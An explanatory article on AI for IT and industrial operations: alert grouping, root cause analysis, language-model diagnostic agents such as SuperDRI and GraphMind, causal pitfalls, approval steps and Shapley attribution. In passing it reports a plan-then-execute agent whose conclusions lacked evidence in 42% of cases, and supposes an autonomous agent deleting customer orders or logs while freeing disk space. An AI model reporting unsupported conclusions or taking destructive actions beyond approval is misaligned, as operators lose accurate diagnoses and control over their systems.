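# AI that correlates alerts and proposes operational actions, and the risk of relying on components whose reasoning cannot be inspected

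## Telemetry, alerts and the work of finding a cause

Operations is the work of keeping a computer system or an industrial plant running. Operators watch for signs of trouble, work out the cause and fix it, often at night and under time pressure. They increasingly use AI to group incoming warnings, name a probable cause, and propose or apply a fix. Many of the newer systems run on large language models, and nobody can follow in detail how such a model gets from the data to its answer. An operator may therefore have to restart a payment system or shut a valve based on a diagnosis that nobody has checked.

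The example throughout is an online shop. Its website consists of three separate programs, which engineers call services, one each for checkout, payment and login. All three keep their records in the same database. One evening the disk that holds the database fills up, and the database can no longer write anything. Checkout cannot save an order, payment cannot record a charge and login cannot open a session. Within minutes all three services raise alerts.

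### Telemetry, alerts and incidents

Engineers learn about the full disk through telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* in the documentation for OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit that collects such data, describes three main kinds. A log is a timestamped message, such as a line from the database recording that a write failed for lack of space. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as the percentage of the disk in use or the share of checkouts that fail. A distributed trace records the path of one request through several services and times each step. For a customer who pressed "pay" that evening, it would show the request passing quickly through checkout and then stalling at the database. Engineers can rarely follow a request this way from logs alone, because a log line usually lacks the context of where the call came from.

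An alert is a notice sent when telemetry crosses a limit or looks abnormal. An incident is a fault or disruption that needs a response. The shop has at least three alerts for one incident, and this kind of mismatch causes much of the difficulty in this field.

Most alerts come from a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a rule at a large internet firm, called Company-X in the paper: a query that fetches the data, a condition (such as processor use above 80%), settings for how often to check and how long the condition must last, and notes for whoever receives the alert. Industrial plants call much the same thing an "alarm". In the chemical process that *OperAItor* (2026) uses to test AI agents, a high alarm switches on when the measured value x reaches a limit L, but switches off only when x < L − h. The margin h keeps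 the alarm from repeatedly switching on and off when the value hovers near the limit. With a limit of 90% and a margin of 5 points, an alert on disk use would start at 90% and clear only below 85%.

### Why one fault raises many alerts

Services fail together because they depend on one another. A dependency graph maps which components call, host or supply which others, and in a big company it is dense. The one that Microsoft researchers built for *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) has 610 services and more than 5,500 links. Each service team writes its own alert rules, so a failure that spreads through dependencies triggers alerts from many teams within a short time, which engineers call an alert storm.

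The example of the shop's evening only slightly simplifies what happens in practice. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied two years of alerts at Huawei Cloud and included a sample from one morning in May 2021. At 06:36 the block storage service, which supplies disk space to other services, raised an alert for a full disk. Two minutes later the database service, which stores its data there, began raising alerts for failed writes. The storage alert was labelled "Major", while the database alerts had the higher label "Critical".

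So an engineer who started with the most severe alert would have started in the wrong place, even though its label was correct. Severity labels come from rules written in advance for each service, and a database that cannot save data is in a critical state. The label shows how serious the problem is in that service but doesn't identify where it began.

Traffic can push symptoms even further from their cause. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which a new release of a payment service keeps data in memory that it should discard. Memory fills, the service pauses to clean up, and payment calls slow down. Checkout then retries the slow calls, and the added load slows everything further. Such retries and queues can make an affected downstream component look more abnormal than the one that started the problem.

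The number of alerts is also a poor guide. In one storm at Huawei Cloud, Yang and colleagues counted 2,751 alerts in five hours, or about 550 an hour. Experienced engineers estimated that a team can handle at most around 200 an hour. One lowest-severity warning, about how many processes of one program were running, made up around 30% of the alerts in each hour.

A symptom can appear far from the fault that caused it. In August 2023 Toyota suspended production at its Japanese plants because the servers that process parts orders had stopped. Data Center Dynamics' *Toyota forced to shut down plants in Japan* put the number of plants at 14. Toyota said a database had run out of disk space during maintenance. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way, so staff could not switch to it.

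### From the first alert to the review

Accounts of incident response divide it into different stages. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) includes a triage stage, in which engineers judge severity and choose the team to investigate, while *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a process that ends with a postmortem, a written review of what happened. Both accounts fit into five steps: detect, group, diagnose, mitigate and review.

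In the shop, detection happens when the three alert rules fire. Grouping, or event correlation, means recognising that the three alerts probably stem from one fault, so that three teams do not investigate it separately. Diagnosis includes root cause analysis, which means finding the component and fault that caused the other symptoms. An engineer might notice that every slow distributed trace ends at the database, and then find the log line about disk space. Mitigation restores service to customers, here by adding disk space or clearing old files. In the review, engineers work out why the disk filled. If a backup job has stopped deleting its old copies, for example, the new space will also fill unless somebody repairs the job.

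That last step shows that "the cause" is partly a choice. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, and allow for several at once. By that definition, the backup job is a better answer than the full disk. Restarting checkout would do nothing, though it might look like a sensible response to the checkout alert.

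At a cloud company, this work falls to on-call engineers, who take turns carrying a pager or phone. Google's *Being On-Call* gives five minutes as a typical response time for services that customers use directly. A service that must be up 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so engineers have little time to diagnose a problem. Many teams have a primary engineer and a secondary one who handles what the first misses. Handling an incident, including the review afterwards, takes six hours on average, so Google sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift. The chapter also warns that when an alert fires for the fourth time in a week and the first three had the same external cause, the engineer is tempted to assume that cause again.

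A security operations centre follows similar steps, except that the cause may be an intruder trying not to be found. Junior analysts commonly sort the alerts and pass the serious ones to senior colleagues, who can cut a machine off from the network or lock an account. Some grouping is easy, such as treating ten thousand failed logins on one machine as one case. Linking the stages of an attack is harder. One family of methods in the survey *Alert Correlation Algorithms* (2018) links them by matching the consequences of one alert to the preconditions of the next, and it needs more knowledge of the particular network than any other family in the survey.

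Industrial control rooms run on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control room at a cheese production line, where an operator and a shift supervisor work 12-hour shifts around the clock. The operator chooses the response to an alert, and the automated system carries it out. For one alert, the prescribed response is to press a button that flushes a milk container with cleaning fluid. If a faulty sensor raised the alert and the container still holds milk, pressing it ruins the milk, and workers usually notice about five minutes later, when the product comes out green. The milk can't be recovered, whereas a web service can often be restored to its previous version.

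Acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the process, but plants have a further layer of defence. In *OperAItor*'s process, a condition that worsens after the alarm triggers an interlock (an automatic protective action) and finally a plant stop.

### Event correlation before language models

Control-room operators faced this problem first. By 1968, a computer at Oldbury in England was analysing alarms against fault patterns that engineers had worked out in advance, according to *Application of a computerised alarm-analysis system to a nuclear power station* (Patterson, 1968). *Alarm analysis and display at Wylfa nuclear power station* (Welbourne, 1968) describes a similar one in Wales. Most plants had no such system. *A method for process computer alarm analysis* (Andow, 1973) notes that operators usually had to diagnose the trouble themselves from the pattern of alarms, sometimes with very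 little time. A later review, *The Propagation of Faults in Process Plants* (Andow, Lees and Murphy), found barely any computer alarm analysis outside the nuclear industry.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated the 1979 partial meltdown of an American nuclear reactor, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in 1994.

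Telecommunications companies were correlating alarms in the 1970s, and in the early 1980s they began to apply techniques from AI and database research to alarms from telephone switches. The practice then spread to computer networks. The simplest method used hand-written rules, such as "if event X and event Y arrive, report Z". *Assured Service Quality by Improved Fault Management* (Hanemann, Sailer and Schmitz, 2004) reviewed the methods then on the market and described rules as fast and more or less readable. An auditor could read the rule that had fired and see why. But experts had to rewrite rules whenever the network changed, and no rule matched a fault that nobody had foreseen. Rules in large sets also interacted in ways their writers had not expected, so people who could read every rule might still fail to predict the output.

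The codebook method turned the same knowledge into a table. Each fault has a code, a row with a one for each alert it should cause and a zero for every other alert. With the alerts in the order disk, checkout, payment, login, a full disk in the shop has the code 1111, and an expired login certificate has 0001. The correlator picks the fault whose code differs from the observed alerts in the fewest places. Suppose the disk is full but the disk alert goes missing. The observed pattern is 0111, which is one place away from the full disk and two from the certificate, so the correlator still picks the full disk. If the checkout alert also goes missing, the pattern is 0011, which is closer to the certificate, so the correlator picks the wrong fault. Anyone can redo this arithmetic and see which missing alert changed the answer.

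Gruschke (1998), in *Integrated Event Management*, used a dependency graph instead. The correlator matches each alert to a component, then searches the graph for something on which all or most of those components depend. Given alerts from checkout, payment and login, it would find the database they share, and then the disk the database runs on. The method assumes that two independent faults rarely happen at about the same time; when they do, it finds only one. It also depends on an accurate graph, and Gruschke expected real graphs to be incomplete. An outdated graph could leave an administrator worse off than having no correlator. Gruschke thought that keeping the graph up to date was the worst case for software engineers, because many people would have to maintain a complex program continuously and without mistakes.

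There are now too many alert rules to maintain by hand. Yu and colleagues counted 200,000 across more than 200 systems at Company-X, including 59,607 in a single system. Rules there often stay in force indefinitely. More than 70% of the systems average at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produce tens of thousands a day even when nothing has failed. These rules raise alerts rather than group them, but engineers at Huawei Cloud, who also wrote correlation rules by hand, could not cover every dependency either.

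The research firm Gartner coined the term AIOps in 2016 for using AI to run IT systems. In AIOps, a model learns from past telemetry which alerts tend to occur together, so engineers no longer have to write down every connection. Language models came later, first to summarise alerts and then as diagnostic agents that use tools to query telemetry step by step and return a diagnosis or an action.

### Opaque components and three uses of AI

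Learned models ease the maintenance problem but are harder to audit. An opaque component is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose steps between them they cannot check in practice. An engineer with access to a model can print every number inside it and still be unable to say why the answer was the disk and not the payment service. Given how large rule sets behaved, the difference from older systems is one of degree, but it is a big one, since a patient person could replay Gruschke's search link by link. An opaque diagnosis may well be right, but the operator has to confirm it some other way, by going back to the telemetry or by trying the fix and watching what happens.

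How much this matters depends on how the operator uses the answer. When AI only groups alerts, the likely harm is that it hides a problem. If someone were attacking the shop's login service on the same evening, a model that filed the login alert under "database" would hide the attack, though anyone who looked could still find the alert in the records. When AI proposes an action, a wrong diagnosis can lead an engineer to restart checkout while the disk stays full. The engineer can still refuse if there is time and some reason to doubt the proposal. When AI carries out the action itself, the engineer can't refuse unless the system includes an approval step. An agent that frees disk space by deleting files might delete customer orders, or the logs that pointed to the backup job.

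Zhao and colleagues make a related distinction between advising, investigating and changing a live system. They audited 22 language-model systems from the research literature, which excludes systems that companies run but have not published. Fourteen only advise. Six also gather evidence themselves but change nothing, and two can take a restricted set of actions to change the system they work on. The researchers found no controlled comparison of either of those two in live service that measured recovery and side effects.

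## How AI systems get from alerts to a proposed action

After the shop's disk fills up, software has to notice the trouble, group the alerts, find a likely cause and pick an action before an engineer reads "clear space on the database disk". Language models are mostly used in the later stages. Yu and colleagues chose a small graph model to filter the incoming alerts at Company-X because a language model would have been too expensive and too slow for that volume of alerts.

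### Detection

On a normal day the shop's database answers in 200 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. Under the three-sigma rule, a reading is abnormal if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, so an alert fires above 200 + 3 × 20 = 260 milliseconds. It also fires below 140, which is useful because a database that suddenly answers in 5 milliseconds may be rejecting every request. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) used this rule to turn raw metrics into alerts in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, which tested language models on root cause analysis.

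The three-sigma rule saves engineers from choosing a limit for every metric. Yu and colleagues trace many false alarms at Company-X to limits, such as 40% processor use, that stay the same when traffic changes. But the three-sigma rule produces false alarms too. If healthy response times follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of them lie above the upper limit. With one reading a minute, that is roughly two false alerts a day from a single metric, and nearly 20,000 a day for a company watching 10,000 such metrics. The rule can also miss a slow decline. If the database gets slightly slower every day and the software keeps recalculating the mean from recent data, the limit rises along with the response times.

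Riddell and colleagues applied an isolation forest to distributed traces, using the response times and status codes of calls between each pair of services. The algorithm cuts the data at random places until each point stands alone, and counts the cuts. Suppose calls from checkout to the database take between 180 and 220 milliseconds, except for one that takes 3,000. A random cut between 180 and 3,000 has a 98.6% chance of landing above 220, which isolates the slow call. Separating a call of 199 milliseconds from one of 201 takes many more cuts. The forest repeats this with many sets of random cuts and flags the points that need few of them on average. Nobody has to supply examples of faults beforehand.

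Logs need different treatment because they are text. A program called Drain splits each line into a fixed template and the parts that vary. For example, it reduces ten thousand lines reporting failed writes, each naming a volume and its free bytes, to one template and a list of the volumes and numbers. Riddell and colleagues kept error messages and rare templates as alerts. When a template occurred very often, they kept only its first line for each component, so that everything would fit within the amount of text a model can read at once. This preserves when the trouble began but not how fast it grew.

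Templates also break when developers reword log messages. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on language models and logs, many of which use a language model as the parser to handle unfamiliar formats. Some systems skip templates and give the model raw or lightly cleaned log lines. This avoids parsing errors, but it also removes an intermediate result that an engineer could have inspected.

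At Company-X, scheduled restarts of one machine set off a burst of alerts every night, although nothing is wrong. To find such noise, Yu and colleagues add an artificial alert that fires every minute and look for real alerts that are active alongside it most of the time. This method can mistake a real warning for noise. If the shop had set the threshold for its disk-usage alert too low and the alert had been on for weeks, it would still look like noise on the evening the disk filled.

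### Grouping

The crudest way to group alerts is by time. *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ran for four months at a large cloud provider ("Cloud X"). The system first separates alerts by region, then sorts them into ten-minute windows. A new window starts every five minutes, so an incident on the border of one window falls wholly inside the next. Grouping by time alone would merge everything that goes wrong in the same ten minutes, so the system needs further evidence.

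An AI system can correlate alerts by comparing their wording. Similar titles are a good sign of duplicates, but a poor guide to a fault that spreads between different kinds of equipment. For example, the titles of the alerts from a failure at Cloud X in January 2023 have almost no words in common. Low voltage in a solid-state drive blocked storage operations, which made a storage node and then a whole cluster unhealthy, and finally cut connections to a data store that applications use.

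Kuang and colleagues therefore rely on two other measures. The first is the share of past windows containing alert A that also contained alert B. They calculate this in both directions and keep the larger share, T. The second is the distance between the alerts in a graph of services, scaled to a number d between 0 and 1. The software builds this graph from past failures rather than from an architecture diagram. Whenever alerts from two services belonged together, it draws a link from the service that raised its alert earlier to the one that raised it later. It then takes random walks along the links and places alerts close together if they tend to appear near each other on the same walks. The software groups two alerts if their final score, T − 3.5 × d, is positive. The researchers chose 3.5 after trying values from 0 to 10.

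Here is the calculation for the shop, with invented counts and a distance of 0.10 throughout.

| Pair of alerts | Past windows with each | Windows with both | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout, payment | 20 and 25 | 16 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 |
| Payment, login | 25 and 30 | 15 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| Disk, checkout | 4 and 20 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10 |

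The system correctly groups the checkout, payment and login alerts but leaves out the disk alert. This false split is serious because the disk alert points to the cause. The disk alert fires when the disk is 90% full, and on three of the four earlier occasions somebody cleared space before any write failed. Because staff prevented those failures, the records make the disk alert look unrelated to the others.

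A coincidence can cause a false merge. Suppose on another evening a faulty release slows payment, and within the same ten minutes an attacker guessing passwords sets off the login alert. The score is still 0.25, because it depends on which alerts fired, not why, so the software files the attack under the payment problem. Lowering the weight from 3.5 to 2 would fix the false split, because the disk pair would then score 0.05, but it would also raise the score of payment and login to 0.40.

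Alerts that fire constantly cause another kind of false merge. If a routine reminder appears in 900 of 1,000 windows, including 18 of the 20 with a checkout alert, T is 0.90 even though the two alerts are unrelated. To catch this, Kuang and colleagues also divide the number of windows with both alerts by the number with at least one, here 18/902 or about 0.02, and discard pairs with a very low result. Rare alerts can also score low on this test, as the disk and checkout alerts do at 1/23, or about 0.04.

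The system gives pairs with a negative score to a language model, along with summaries of the written procedures for both alerts, and the model judges whether the alerts have the same cause. Summarising one procedure took more than ten seconds at Cloud X, so the model checks only these pairs. It might well link the shop's disk alert to the related alerts, though the documents can also mislead it. One Cloud X procedure for high disk usage explains that data can't be written, but then lists the impact as "no effects on service". Because pairs with a positive score never reach the language model, this second stage can correct a false split but not a false merge.

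In security centres, alerts from the same attack can come from very different products. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a deceptive email, continues with a stolen password and a move to other machines, and ends with data leaving the network. A mail filter, a login monitor and a firewall may each detect one step. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) links such alerts by their shared properties, then uses a neural network to compare the resulting graph with graphs of earlier incidents. This worked for types of attack that produce graphs of 10 to 100 nodes. *Contrastive Learning for Correlating Network Incidents* (2025) learns from raw monitoring data instead of alerts which network incidents resemble each other, so it can pick up changes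 too slight to trigger an alert.

### Grouping alarms on a power grid

Grid control rooms have the same problem on a larger scale. Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, reports on a prototype built with data from AEMO, which runs Australia's electricity system. Two months of records contained 8.8 million alarms, most of them about communications and computer systems rather than the grid itself. Counting alarms would also have missed an important fault in June 2023, which caused no major rise in their number.

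The prototype first uses a small neural network to classify an alarm as part of an incident or not, based on five facts (its location, category, priority, piece of equipment and on/off status). The software then converts the alarm's text into numbers, measures its distance from past alarms, and shows the operator the most similar earlier incident. A distance of zero means an identical match. The earlier incident serves as a fairly useful explanation because the operator can look it up and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

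Kelly reports an accuracy of 93% on 82 test records and warns that the sample is small. Only 16 of those records belonged to an incident, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 80%. An accuracy of 93% means about six mistakes, and if all six were missed incidents, the network would have missed more than a third of them. Some of the training labels may also be wrong. Operators labelled some alarms by hand, but the software also marked alarms from the affected stations as part of an incident if they fell within 30 minutes of it. Any unrelated alarms in that window would have trained the network to group alarms incorrectly.

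The team also found that alarm data alone could not distinguish planned maintenance from a fault, because a circuit breaker raises the same alarm when it opens for either reason. The prototype therefore checks the register of planned outages and shows the operator whether the match involves one.

The prototype did not go into live use during the project. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that funded it, lists no progress on the topic in 2024/25, and the next stage turned to the design of operators' displays. For that stage, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) tracked operators' eyes during training, as reported in *Control Room of the Future*. One operator investigating an alarm switched 14 times between ten windows from four applications in two and a half minutes. This workload helps explain why staff at AEMO asked for AI that filters alarms. Choi (2026), in a separate presentation also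 called *Control Room of the Future*, says American developers face two obstacles. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training sets, and a model may never have been trained on the extreme cases that matter most.

### Diagnosis

After grouping the alerts, the system tries to identify the component where the trouble began. Many tools rank candidates on the dependency graph, often with a random walk. Suppose checkout calls both payment and the database, payment calls the database, and the database uses the disk. The walk starts at checkout, where customers notice the failure, and moves to something that checkout depends on. It is more likely to move to a component whose telemetry rises and falls with the failed checkouts. If payment's errors correlate at 0.9 with those failures and the database's errors at 0.6, the walk goes to payment with a probability of 0.9/1.5, or 60%, and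 straight to the database with a probability of 40%. From payment it can only continue to the database, and from there to the disk. All walks therefore reach the database and the disk, but only 60% pass through payment, so the database and the disk rank highest even though payment's symptoms fit better.

An engineer can redo that calculation. But the walk can only rank what is in the graph, and the graph probably doesn't include the backup job that stopped deleting its old copies.

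A diagnostic agent can follow a lead beyond the graph. In the most common design, called ReAct, the language model writes a few sentences about what to check (a thought), sends a query through a tool (an action), reads the result (an observation) and then writes again. In the shop, the agent might begin by noting that three failing services share a database. It queries the database's error log and finds a message about disk space. It then asks for disk use over the past month and finds that it has risen steadily, which is odd because the shop's sales have been flat. So it checks the scheduled jobs and finds that the backup job last deleted a file three weeks ago. Each query depends on the previous result, and an agent that stopped after the first would have reported only that the disk was full.

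A plan-then-execute agent writes out a plan for the whole investigation, then works through it, usually with some freedom to revise. An engineer can read the plan before any query runs. The approach also suits problems that already have a written guide. *Agentic Troubleshooting Guide Automation for Incident Management* (Mao, 2025) describes StepFly, which runs a troubleshooting guide as a graph of steps and carries out independent steps at the same time. This cut running time by 33% to 70% for guides that allow parallel steps. Databricks' own agent also works in parallel. When an incident fires, it starts three lines of investigation before the engineer has opened a laptop. One of them checks the cloud infrastructure, the network and shared databases.

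In the simplest design, the model receives all the alerts and a description of the system, and returns a diagnosis in a single pass without querying anything. This avoids the risk of a long investigation going off course, but the model can't look up facts missing from its input. If the description omits a relevant backup job, for example, the model can only guess at it.

Riddell and colleagues ran all three designs with openly available models, none of them near today's best, and found that the single pass often named the faulty component about as accurately as the two designs with more steps. Small models in particular failed when they had to plan. But when the stronger models explored, more of the paths they gave from cause to symptom existed in the dependency graph.

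### SuperDRI, a system that learns from old incidents

Some of what an on-call engineer knows appears in no guide. It sits in the tickets of past incidents, in the form of half-explained queries and notes like "restarted, fine now". Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, in *SuperDRI*, describe a system that Microsoft uses for its cloud databases and that tries to recover this knowledge. (DRI stands for "designated responsible individual", Microsoft's term for the engineer on call.)

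In the first of two phases, before any new incident, language models read the tickets from more than 1,300 past incidents, covering a year, and turn them into a graph with over 10,000 nodes. A node can be a problem, such as a query that times out, or an action, such as a diagnostic query or a restart. Other nodes name the area a problem or action belongs to. Links record that one problem causes another, that an action resolves a problem, or that one action usually follows another. The software merges nodes that mean the same thing. Between 80% and 90% of the actions are queries, so the graph mostly records what engineers checked.

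When a new incident arrives, a coordinating agent searches the graph for similar problems and retrieves the surrounding nodes. A planner picks the most promising actions. If none fits, the search moves to a different part of the graph. A second agent writes the query, filling in details such as the region and time. This agent has read-only access to telemetry and only the permissions of the engineer who asked. The engineer can inspect and change a query before running it, and SuperDRI stores the correction for next time.

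The query agent passes on a summary of what it found instead of the rows themselves, so the coordinating agent reasons from another model's reading of the data. SuperDRI also treats an empty result as a failure. In a test on 100 incidents, 222 of 957 queries failed at the first attempt, and 138 of those had returned no rows. The agent then tries again with a different time range, filter or table, which often helps because many first attempts search the wrong place. But an empty result is sometimes the right answer. If the question is whether the database logged any disk errors, an empty result is evidence against a full disk, and an agent that keeps changing the query until it gets rows could lose that evidence.

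On 61 incidents not included in the graph, SuperDRI reached a mitigation in more than 90% of cases, and an average of 2.4 of its actions matched something the engineers had done. It typically took seven to ten actions, regardless of how many the engineers had needed. Zhu and colleagues see this as efficient, but it could also mean that the agent puts the same effort into easy and hard incidents. A high rate of completed investigations is weak evidence of correctness, and published measurements of accuracy vary widely.

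*GraphMind*, a companion paper (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kinds of nodes and links but gives each link a weight that can change with use. After an investigation, the software scores the result, partly with a language model as judge, and adds weight to every link on the path if the score is at least 0.8 out of 1. Feedback from an engineer takes precedence where it exists. The software can then use the weights to choose which links to follow, in proportion to log(1 + weight) in the basic setting. A link with a weight of 9 is then about 3.3 times as likely to be followed as one with a weight of 1, rather than nine times, which leaves some room for unusual explanations. Still, a diagnosis that scores well becomes easier to reach again, even if it was wrong. The paper lists too much concentration on busy paths as an unsolved problem.

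Zhu and colleagues also connected the *GraphMind* graph to a general-purpose agent that plans once and then executes. This agent ran 2.4 successful queries per incident, compared with 10.0 for their own step-by-step design. Of its conclusions, 42% had no support in the evidence it had collected, compared with 3.8% for the step-by-step design. They note that the comparison was not controlled, because the general-purpose agent had not been set up for this kind of search.

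### Why correlation does not settle the cause

All these methods rely heavily on events that occur together, which limits what they can establish. Suppose the checkout service abandons any database call that takes longer than a second and retries it up to twice.

On Monday at 20:00, a hardware fault slows the database's disk. Calls time out, and checkout's retries add to the load. On Tuesday the hardware is fine, but at 19:58 a new release of checkout goes live and mistakenly waits only 0.2 seconds for the database to respond. The database takes 0.2 seconds on average, so roughly half of all calls time out and checkout retries them. The extra load slows the database, and more calls fail. By 20:10 the two evenings look the same, with a slow database, many retries and customers who can't pay.

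The correlation between slow responses and retries is the same in either direction, so it doesn't indicate which caused the other. Grouping puts the same alerts together on both evenings. The dependency graph is also the same, since checkout calls the database both days. A random walk that moves from each service to the things it depends on will identify the database, or its disk, as the cause both times, which is wrong on Tuesday.

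A diagnostic agent that reads the same telemetry has the same evidence to work from, however fluent its explanation. Riddell and colleagues sorted their models' reasoning errors into 16 types, and several apply here: blaming the component that reports a symptom, getting the order of events wrong, and claiming a causal link that neither the alerts nor the graph supports. A graph of past incidents doesn't solve this problem. When experts checked 30 tickets for *GraphMind*, the software's extraction of "causes" links scored 0.98 out of 1, but this score measures only whether the graph matches the tickets. If engineers wrongly blamed the database on every evening like Tuesday, the graph will contain the same mistake.

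Timing is the most obvious way to tell the two cases apart. On Monday the database slowed before the retries began, and on Tuesday the retries began first. Telemetry recorded every second would show this difference, but a ten-minute window would not, because it keeps only the fact that both alerts occurred. The order of the alerts can also mislead. If the rule for slow responses waits five minutes before it fires and the rule for retries waits one, the retry alert comes first on both evenings. Even the true order of events doesn't prove that the first caused the second, since a third event may have caused both.

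A record of changes can help more. An engineer who sees that a new checkout release went live two minutes before the trouble has good reason to suspect it. The Australian prototype uses its register of planned outages in the same way, and Microsoft has built a graph of its network that shows changes next to incidents and tickets. But large companies change something all the time, so there is nearly always a recent release to suspect, even when it isn't the cause.

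The strongest evidence comes from an intervention, which means changing one thing and watching what happens. Here an engineer could block retries for a few minutes. The database would recover on Tuesday, because nothing is wrong with it, but on Monday it would still be slow even with normal traffic. A restart would be a much poorer test because it discards the waiting calls. The database may then speed up for a while on either evening, and whoever ordered the restart will be tempted to conclude that the database was at fault.

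An intervention can also mislead by fixing the cause of an outage without ending the outage. Suppose the healthy database can handle 1,000 calls a second and customers generate 600. If every call fails and checkout sends each one three times, 1,800 calls arrive each second. Replacing the faulty disk restores the capacity to 1,000, but 1,800 calls a second still arrive as long as they keep timing out. An agent that watches for improvement might then wrongly rule out the disk as the cause.

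An agent with read-only access, such as SuperDRI's query agent, can collect two of the three kinds of evidence. It can look up the timing and, if it has access, the change records. The third kind requires acting on the live system, so the agent has to ask someone to do that or be allowed to do it itself.

### Choosing an action

Each of the usual actions repairs a different kind of fault. A restart clears whatever a program has built up in memory. A rollback returns a service to its previous version, which helps when a recent change caused the fault, as on Tuesday. A failover moves the work to a standby system, which would help with Monday's slow disk. None of them reliably helps when the disk is full. The disk is still full after the database restarts, the previous version of checkout can't save orders either, and a standby that holds a copy of the same data may have run out of space too.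 The diagnosis matters so much because, on each evening, most of these actions would waste time.

Systems take their proposals from written procedures, from actions that resolved similar incidents, or from a language model that writes a new one. A proposal from a source that engineers have approved can still be unsafe in a particular case. The Cloud X procedure for high disk usage recommends deleting output logs, which in the shop could include the lines that point to the backup job.

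When the cause is uncertain, the best first step is often one that would help under several explanations. Limiting retries reduces the load on the database on both Monday and Tuesday, and it's easy to reverse. A failover is riskier because the standby may lack the last few orders. Choosing sensibly means weighing how likely each cause is against the damage an action would do if the diagnosis were wrong, and a model that returns only its top answer doesn't show how likely the other causes are.

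An organisation can require approval before a query runs, before the agent carries out a plan, or before each command that changes something. Power companies are moving cautiously. EPRI (2026), an American research institute for the power industry, has added basic suggested actions to aLLarMa, its language-model tool for grid alarms. Goodwin and colleagues found that staff at AEMO also wanted recommended actions, provided that people kept oversight. Kelly lists, as one possible use, an agent that drafts a plan for opening and closing circuit breakers and presents it to the operator for approval. The information the operator sees at that point matters as much as the approval step itself. On Tuesday evening, a request to approve "restart the database" would look reasonable to an engineer who didn't know that the agent had never checked for new releases.

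## Why the reasoning is hard to inspect

An engineer who has to approve "restart the database" will want to know why the system chose the database. A small anomaly detector outputs only a number. A language model can explain its answer at length, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer, and some vendors withhold part of the model's reasoning text.

### Feature attribution for learned detectors

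A learned detector turns many metrics into one anomaly score, but no step in its arithmetic corresponds to a reason such as "the disk is full". Engineers therefore often use feature attribution, which divides the score among the metrics. The best-known version computes Shapley values, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose the shop's detector watches two metrics, processor use and database latency (response time), and one evening its score is 0.9. The software runs the detector again with one or both metrics set back to normal. The score is 0.2 when only processor use is abnormal, 0.4 when only latency is, and 0 when neither is. The amount a metric adds to the score therefore depends on the order in which the metrics are added. Processor use adds 0.2 if it is added first, but 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it is added after latency.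 Its Shapley value is the average of these two amounts, 0.35.

| Order | Processor use adds | Latency adds |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use first | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Latency first | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The two values add up to the full score of 0.9. For n metrics, the value of metric i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out metric i. |S| is the number of metrics in the group, and v(S) is the score when only those metrics are abnormal. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i, and the second is what metric i adds to the group's score. Twenty metrics form about a million groups, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample. Someone also has to define "normal", and using last week's average can give different attributions from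 using last year's.

Even as a description of the detector, the attributions are incomplete. The detector scores 0.2 for abnormal processor use alone, 0.4 for abnormal latency alone and 0.9 for both, so 0.3 of the score appears only when both metrics are abnormal at once. The formula splits that 0.3 evenly between them. A different detector that scored 0.35 for processor use alone, 0.55 for latency alone and 0.9 for both would produce the same attributions, although its two metrics don't interact.

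The largest share doesn't identify the cause either. Both metrics could have had the same values on the Monday of the faulty disk as on the Tuesday of the faulty checkout release. The detector would then attribute 0.55 to latency on both evenings, though latency was a symptom each time. The disk and the release get no share because neither is among the detector's inputs.

Attribution may still shorten the search for a cause. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe an explanation dashboard they built with data from the Boxberg power plant in Germany. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds them. They trained it only on normal operation, so it rebuilds abnormal readings badly, and the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. A ring chart shows how much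 each sensor contributes to the error. This is simpler to compute than Shapley values, but one faulty sensor can distort the rebuilt values of healthy ones, because the network rebuilds every reading from the same compressed numbers.

In September 2023 the researchers interviewed five Boxberg operators for about 15 minutes each. Some were trainees, and others had worked there since the plant opened. All of them rated the ring chart highest among the explanations because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to look. They also liked a chart that compared a sensor's actual readings with the expected ones, which their current screens don't show directly. They agreed that the AI should only alert them and never intervene by itself.

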